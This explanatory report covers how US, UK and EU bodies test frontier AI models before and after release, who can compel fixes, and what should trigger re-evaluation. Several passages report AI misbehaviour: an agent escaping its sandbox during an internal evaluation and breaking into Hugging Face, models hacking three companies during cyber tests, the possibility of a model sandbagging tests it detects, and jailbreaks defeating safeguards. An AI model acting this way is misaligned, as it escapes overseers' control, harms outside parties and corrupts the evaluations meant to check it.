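# Government Evaluation of Frontier AI Models Before and After Release: How Often to Test and Who Fixes What Is Found

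## Who tests frontier AI models for governments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known examples are the models behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The term has no fixed technical definition, so lawmakers define it by the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, or the model's measured abilities. A model that is among the most capable one year is ordinary a year or two later. Since 2023, a few government bodies have tested these models, mostly for abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

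An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In a capability evaluation, testers try to find the most a model can achieve at a task, such as a simulated attack on a company network. Safeguards stop a model from giving harmful help, and they include training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. To evaluate them, testers act as attackers and try to get the help anyway. A very capable model can have strong safeguards or hardly any, so testers can infer little about one from the other.

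A chemistry test from October 2026 measures both the capabilities and the safeguards of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's evaluators. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

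Deployment means making a model available to users outside the developer. Before deployment, a government can test a model only if the developer chooses to share it or a law requires the developer to. Access is easier after deployment, though testers may still want things that ordinary customers do not get, such as a version without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run a copy and test it without the developer's permission.

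### The American centre

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a 2023 Biden administration executive order set it up as the AI Safety Institute.

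The institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Under the agreements, NIST would get access to each company's major new models both before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers. The institute and its British counterpart did publish joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

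President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into CAISI, industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation in the name of national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the work changed less than the name, and the centre continued to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

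On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones. According to Tom's Hardware, the agreements now covered all five major American frontier developers. Under the terms outlined in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government may evaluate models before and after their public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not break that number down, so it is unclear how many were repeat tests of models already released.

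Developers take part in this testing voluntarily. No statute establishes the centre, and when the May agreements came out, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would establish it. A developer that declined to sign an agreement, or signed one and then withheld a model, would not break any federal law.

The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because an executive order from Trump requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers how the change in wording has affected the space agency. Most documents about the centre's work use the older name.

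### Measuring and regulating

CAISI is part of NIST, which explains a good deal about what it can and cannot do. NIST dates from 1901. It keeps the official time with atomic clocks and is widely credited for American encryption, cellular and internet standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The services on its website, listed in the menu of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), include instrument calibration, laboratory accreditation, and standard reference materials, which are samples of known composition that a laboratory can use to check its equipment.

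This is the traditional work of a standards body. It publishes methods so that two laboratories measuring the same thing get the same answer, takes measurements itself, and validates other people's instruments and procedures by checking whether they give correct results. This work doesn't oblige manufacturers to do anything. A standard can become binding when someone with a different kind of authority adopts it, such as a regulator who writes it into a rule or a large customer who writes it into a contract. CAISI has some influence through the government's role as a customer. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, it supports the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying.

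Much of what it publishes is also about method. NIST has issued guidance on the statistics of model evaluations, and in late 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user.

A regulator can do all these things and also give orders. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* uses the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a comparison, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. The Trump administration has said it does not want an equivalent for AI. In May 2025 Lutnick described CAISI as a place to find out whether someone had checked a model, and added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre's remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing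 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

When CAISI finds that a model's safeguards fail, it advises the developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to act on that advice. Its example is the Commerce Department's 2026 decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. This is an outsider's judgement of closed-door discussions, and it may understate what the centre contributed.

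A company may be more willing to give an evaluator an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if the evaluator cannot fine it. OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI, which companies don't usually do for an agency they fear. But an evaluator that cannot compel companies to act has few ways to get them to respond to a finding, and the most obvious is to publish it.

### The June 2026 halt and the NSA

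CAISI largely lost that option in June 2026, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Evaluations continued internally. The White House had also instructed CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but the account has held up. At the end of the month, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped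 publishing.

That description is a little too strong, because besides its guidance on methods, the centre has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June. AISI, the British evaluator, also lists a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model. Neither assessment shows the public how a new American model performed in testing before its release, and such testing was the main subject of the May agreements.

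The executive order behind the halt also brought in a second American evaluator, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service. Under Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role. The NSA cannot compel access either, because developers take part voluntarily and the order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement. The administration finalised the framework for this voluntary testing in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

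CAISI's formal remit still covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. In June it mostly lost the freedom to report on this work, along with some standing inside the government. The centre has had no permanent director since its last one resigned, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Because so few of its results are public, outsiders have little way to tell who is right.

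### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates frontier models for the British government. It has run evaluations since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and by February 2024 it had begun testing models before release. Its remit resembles CAISI's and includes testing cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards. Like CAISI, it depends on cooperation from developers. In May 2026, Microsoft signed agreements with both AISI and CAISI covering tests of its frontier models and their safeguards, according to the company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

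Like CAISI, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it seems to get more done. It publishes results on named American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the testing of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. This is suggestive but not a fair count of each body's findings, because CAISI may pass on findings that developers don't publish or that the government has classified. Transformer also credits AISI with more influence within its own government, through its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

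The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator among these bodies. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under those provisions since 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office has since been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A panel of 60 independent experts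 gives the Office technical advice. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor their models once they are on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that if the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. The Office therefore has the strongest legal position of the four evaluators, though the shortest record of using it. CAISI and AISI have evaluated models for years without the power to compel developers to cooperate.

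This division of skill and authority leaves two practical questions. The first is how often a government should retest a model after release, and what should trigger a new test. The second is who must fix the vulnerabilities that tests find, and who can force them to do it. A vulnerability is a weakness in the model or its safeguards that lets someone obtain harmful behaviour.

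## What happens in an evaluation before release

Governments usually first test a model shortly before release, when the developer has a nearly finished model and a launch date in mind. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These evaluations are useful examples because the institutes published what they tested and how the models scored. Both models are weak by the standards of December 2026, but the order of the steps in an evaluation has changed much less than the models have.

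### Access and delivery

An evaluation starts with an agreement about which models the testers will get, in what form, and who may see the results. In the United States, CAISI has signed voluntary agreements of this kind with the five major developers. Companies can lose some privacy by taking part. The Congressional Research Service notes that firms joining the government's newer cyber reviews may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and about the results of the firms' own attempts to break the models.

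An agreement about testing before release can easily miss a model that the developer uses only in-house, and such a model can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype.

The developer then gives the testers a near-final version of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, or remote access to one. The developer may keep training the model until close to the launch, and it adds filters, tools and account rules that the testers may not have seen. If the last round of training makes the model better at using tools, the earlier scores will be too low for the released model.

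### Testing what the model can do

In its cyber tests of o1, the American institute gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, while the best of the comparison models solved 35%. Its successes included three cryptography challenges that none of the others had solved. The ten-point gain on the same tasks suggests a change in hacking ability, though nobody knows what a score of 45% means for the safety of a hospital network. Public challenges also have a weakness, since their solutions may have been in the training data.

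In biology and chemistry, testers use stand-ins because they can't ask a model to help make a real weapon and then see whether it works. These stand-ins include the exam-style questions in DualChem and plans for harmless laboratory procedures that call for similar skills. The results can overstate or understate the danger. A model may answer chemistry questions well but be a poor guide for a beginner in the lab, or it may do badly on exam questions but be very good at spotting why an experiment failed.

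Some evaluators also test for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the authority of the people running it. The methods for this are the least settled. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI policy proposal of the same name, points out that loss of control has no accepted measure. Neither does recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The joint evaluations of 2024 tested for self-improvement only indirectly, by measuring how well the models did software and AI development work.

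Capability tests can themselves be dangerous. The OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face escaped during an internal evaluation from its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards off. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Neither case involved a government evaluator, but any tester who runs a model without safeguards takes the same kind of risk.

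All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model a command line or a web browser, let it attempt a task many times, and sometimes train it further. If they skip this, they may record a failure where a determined attacker with another week would succeed. A score is safest to read as a lower bound on what the model can do. The two institutes called their 2024 findings preliminary and said they had worked with limited time and resources. A capable model may also notice that it is in a test and do worse on purpose, and better prompting won't necessarily fix that.

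### Testing the safeguards

To test safeguards, the evaluators need a different version of the model, with the protections it will have at release. They attack it with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When the American institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

A successful jailbreak is solid evidence that a safeguard is weak, but if the testers find none, that shows mainly that they didn't get through in the time they had. After release, anyone with an account can try, for as long as the model stays on the market. Some protections are also hard to test before release. For example, no one can tell how well banning accounts for repeated misuse works until the model has real users.

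### The report and the decision

The evaluators send their findings to the developer. In 2024 they did this before launch, which gave both companies a chance to act on them. The developer may then summarise the findings in its system card, a document that many developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests it went through. Outsiders learn only what the developer and the evaluator choose to publish, and CAISI has published almost nothing about new American models since June 2026.

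The developer then normally decides whether to release the model. A government evaluator's findings are advice to the developer, unless another part of the government chooses to act on them. Some companies have also added their own earlier checkpoints. For example, OpenAI required its Astra model to go through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before more of its staff could use it. OpenAI set this requirement itself and can change it.

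### What the 2026 executive order added

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate evaluation track for hacking ability. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary programme for giving the government access to models before release, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models.

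When a model crosses the benchmark's classified threshold and the NSA's director designates it a covered frontier model, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access. This access comes before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that this section of the order bars mandatory licensing and preclearance.

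The designation isn't voluntary, though. A developer can refuse access but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and it may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that developers can't see or contest the benchmark. The NSA would struggle to assess a model that nobody outside the company can use, so a designation without the developer's cooperation would probably come after release.

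A model that was unusually good at biology and mediocre at hacking would fall outside this cyber benchmark. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. The paper acknowledges that an extra assessor would add time and cost, and the 30-day window leaves little room for delay. It would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which the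 order leaves undefined.

The White House shared a draft of the framework with the frontier developers in late July and took their comments. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that talks on next steps had begun by the time the White House finished the framework in August. The text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell where the threshold was or what participating developers had agreed to.

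The administration has since added private auditing. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is also voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But pressure on companies seems to be growing. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

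### What companies and lawmakers have proposed

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law in the same week as the executive order. The law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could not approve or block them. About a week later Anthropic proposed its Advanced AI Framework, which is much closer to aviation safety regulation. According to Khan, it would let the government block a model that failed its tests, or reverse its deployment.

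Anthropic's position looked different in a draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework.

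Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This criticism has some force because the bill's threshold includes the word "imminent". An evaluation can show that a model is able to help with an attack, but it will rarely show that anyone is about to carry one out, so an evaluator could find a serious capability and still not meet the threshold.

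Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay of 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals. They include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access". They also include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop an even more advanced successor. This wait is not a testing window before public release. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down isn't enough.

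In Congress, four measures would go beyond voluntary testing in different ways:

- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
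- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, and it is the only one of the three newest measures with formal backing from both parties.
- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.
- Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. She had introduced the original in July with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who has not formally joined the new version.

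None of these is law. The table lists them alongside the executive order and the company proposals. In several rows, the testers are independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government licenses or registers to assess developers and their models.

| Scheme | Status | Who tests | For how long | Who can block a release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | In force, access voluntary | Federal agencies, with the NSA designating models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nobody under this section | Congressional Research Service |
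| OpenAI blueprint, June | Company proposal | CAISI | Until a set deadline | Nobody | Khan |
| Anthropic framework, June | Company proposal | Testers in a regime modelled on aviation | No period reported | The government, if a model fails | Khan |
| Anthropic draft bill, October | Company proposal | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Periodic checks, with imminent risks reported within 72 hours | The government, above the damage or casualty threshold | Bot Mutiny |
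| Amodei's proposals, 30 November | Company proposal | Independent evaluators, some embedded in the company | No testing period reported | The government, if it deems a model unsafe | Common Dreams |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced bill | NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The government, since release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | MeriTalk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators embedded in companies | Before internal or external deployment, no period reported | The Commerce Secretary | Hashim and colleagues |
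| MONITOR Act | Introduced bill | Independent verification organizations | Until approval, no period reported | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Hashim and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed revision of a bill | Independent verification organizations | No period reported | The government, if a model is dangerous | Hashim and colleagues |

The biggest disagreement among the binding proposals is about who does the testing. Gottheimer wants the government to do it because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors that would first have to be built. Supporters of private verifiers answer that the field is moving too quickly for fixed rules. King, in *The FRONTIER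 Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece on an earlier draft of that bill, argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests on the grounds that the tests don't exist yet.

Payment is a weak point of private evaluation. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the results. That rule removes the most obvious incentive to favour the developer, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be agreeable. Licensing evaluators through the government helps only if the licensing office is willing to revoke licences.

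The proposals also differ in what they mean by a test. As King describes the original FRONTIER Act, the verifier judges whether a developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it. This is an audit of the company, which it could pass without any outsider having tested its newest model by attacking it. Only about five developers would have to retain a verifier under the July text, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers in the bill's lower tiers would face fewer requirements. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when or before it deployed a new model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

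Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the models themselves against government standards before a company used them internally. It is the only recent bill that would place government staff inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three newest proposals. Its main drawback is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

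Who can block a product has changed as the bills developed. Under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found a product too dangerous could not stop it, and a state or federal attorney general would have had to ask a court to do so. The July bill gave the Commerce Secretary power to suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The MONITOR Act goes further than either by requiring a licence for release, so the regulator would not need to prove an emergency.

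Another proposal, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act from July, would set up a framework for testing before deployment. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require federal approval for high-risk systems and testing in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is an outline rather than a bill. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January lapses. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, under a president who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

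### Voluntary testing or a binding gate

The best argument for voluntary testing is that the tests are immature. If Congress made a passing score the condition for release, it would have to choose a test, and there is no accepted test for loss of control. Binding rules are also slow to change because, as Khan notes, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons when it revises one. An evaluator that doesn't have to follow these steps can replace a bad test within a week. Voluntary access has also produced substantive work, including tests of unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and a company may share as little as it can if it expects that the government could block a release. The administration also makes an economic argument, citing overly burdensome regulation and competition abroad.

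Critics reply that a developer can withdraw just when a test matters most. A company that has seen a worrying result and has a rival about to launch has a strong incentive to cut the testing short. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Uncertainty about the tests doesn't obviously favour leaving the decision to developers either, because a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch is a poor judge of a result that is hard to interpret.

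Supporters of a binding gate usually begin by comparing AI with other industries. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The comparison is fair but limited, because AI has no equivalent of the crash tests that engineers trust for cars. Third Way argues more persuasively that the White House already decides ad hoc which models come out, through executive orders and export controls like those on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. This is already a kind of gate, but it has no published test or timetable. A statute with stated criteria would restrain officials as well as companies.

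However, requiring models to pass an evaluation before release is only as effective as the evaluators are. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too small for systematic assessment. Overworked evaluators might approve models without testing them properly, and the public would then trust a certificate that meant little. An evaluation before public release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a developer's own test. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's proposals address this by moving the checks to before internal use. That seems right, but it gives evaluators more work and requires them to start earlier.

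Much of this dispute conflates the power to make a developer submit its model for testing with the power to block the model's release, though a law could grant one without the other. The immaturity of the tests is a serious objection to a power to block releases, especially if a statute fixes a pass mark. It is a weak objection to compulsory testing, because evaluators improve their tests by running them on new models. OpenAI's blueprint proposes compulsory testing with no veto. A developer could then receive an alarming report and launch anyway, so this approach would also need some emergency power.

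### When the deadline passes first

Testing can run late for ordinary reasons, such as a fault in the model when it arrives, a specialist who is busy with another company's launch, or an early result that needs a second look. The proposals differ on what happens by default in these cases, more than you would expect from their headline time limits.

Under the executive order, the government asks for at most 30 days, and the developer may release the model at any time, even before they run out. OpenAI's blueprint makes the test compulsory, but a developer could still release the model if CAISI had not finished by the deadline. Khan concludes that this requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The American AI Security Act would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government did not finish its review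 on time, the developer could release the model, and the NSA would have no more power under that review than CAISI has now.

A default of release protects developers from a slow or hostile agency, which could otherwise block a product by never finishing its review. It also gives the agency a reason to hurry. But it rewards developers for delaying the evaluation. A company could deliver a faulty copy of its model on the first day, answer questions slowly, and be free to launch on day 60 with the hardest tests undone. The most complex models would be the most likely to be released untested, because they take the longest to evaluate.

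Licensing has the opposite default. If the MONITOR Act requires approval before release, a developer cannot release a model until its review is finished. Similarly, a drug does not become legal to sell in the United States when the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date for a decision. For AI, this default would have serious drawbacks, at least at first. A regulator with too few testers could halt every frontier release without having found anything wrong, and it would come under heavy political pressure to approve models it had barely examined.

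American merger law offers a useful compromise for setting a testing deadline. Companies planning a large merger must generally notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they may close the deal if the government has done nothing. If officials request more information before then, the waiting period pauses until the companies supply it. Under a similar rule for AI, the testing period would begin only once evaluators had a working model and the documents they needed, and it would pause while they waited for answers. This would remove most of what developers could gain by stalling, while still holding the agency to a deadline. It would not help an agency that had the necessary access and information but too few people to run the tests.

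## Which events and dates call for a new evaluation

After evaluators finish testing a model, its developer keeps retraining it, connecting it to new tools and opening it to more customers, and outsiders keep finding better ways to use it. A trigger is an event or date that makes a new evaluation due. Triggers differ most in who can tell when one has occurred, and for several of them only the developer can tell.

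Nearly all existing rules on re-evaluation require the developer to assess its own model again. Only one of the texts below, a bill, would have a government evaluator test the model again after a major change. CAISI and AISI can retest a released model, but no law requires them to.

### A new model, a changed model, more training

The release of a new model is the easiest trigger to observe because the developer announces it, and it covers the biggest jumps in ability. It does not cover models that a company uses only in-house, or anything that happens to a model after release if the model keeps its name. A developer could also avoid triggering an evaluation by presenting a new model as an update of an old one.

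The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers little room to avoid an assessment by calling a new model version 4.1. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most serious risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

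American state laws cover updates through the term "substantial modification", meaning a change to a released model large enough to require a new review. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 and codified at *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report.

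The section doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, requires the framework to explain the developer's method "in detail". The governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's wording, but large developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028.

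So in all three states the developer decides what triggers the duty. A company that wanted to publish fewer reports could define a substantial modification as one that raises its own test scores by a large amount, though it would have to make that definition public and follow it. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer that set a very high threshold and followed it would probably pass.

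A less noticeable way to avoid the trigger is to make many small changes. Each of ten updates might fall short of "substantial," yet the tenth version could be far more capable than the one evaluators tested. A rule can prevent this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last fully evaluated version rather than the previous version. None of the three state laws specifies that comparison, but a developer could adopt it in its framework.

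There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition to developers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk practices while public bodies check what they claim. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. For example, a legislature that tried to list the important kinds of modification in 2024 might have left out ones that matter now. The drawback is that two companies can make the same change to similar models and only one has to report it.

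The federal bills would give the government more say. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing the model's weights and adding a new feature. The definition is partly circular, because developers need it to tell whether a change requires a new assessment, and it defines the change as one that does. It also concerns how the model is deployed, so it's unclear whether it covers retraining a model and serving it exactly as before. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria, which could fix both problems.

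According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would have the NSA review a covered model before its first release and again before "deployment following substantial modifications". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the trigger more loosely, as the release of new versions. The difference matters because a review could last up to 60 days. If every new version counted, a model updated monthly would be under review almost constantly. The frequency of reviews would therefore depend largely on how the Commerce Department's regulations defined "substantial".

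Training compute is a more objective trigger. A rule can require a new evaluation each time the developer has used, say, four times as much computing power as at the last one. This can catch a jump in ability during training, before the developer has a product to announce. The developer knows how much compute it has used, and a company that rents it the chips can estimate the amount, but the public usually can't. A compute trigger misses gains from better data or algorithms, and from letting a model think longer before answering. A developer might also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a big one, if the rule counts only the small model's own training.

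The state laws instead use compute to decide which models they cover. In New York and Illinois, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass that threshold after its release. Once it has done so, a further tenfold increase in compute triggers no new requirements unless the developer considers the result a new or substantially modified model.

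The thresholds also need updating. Under California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them.

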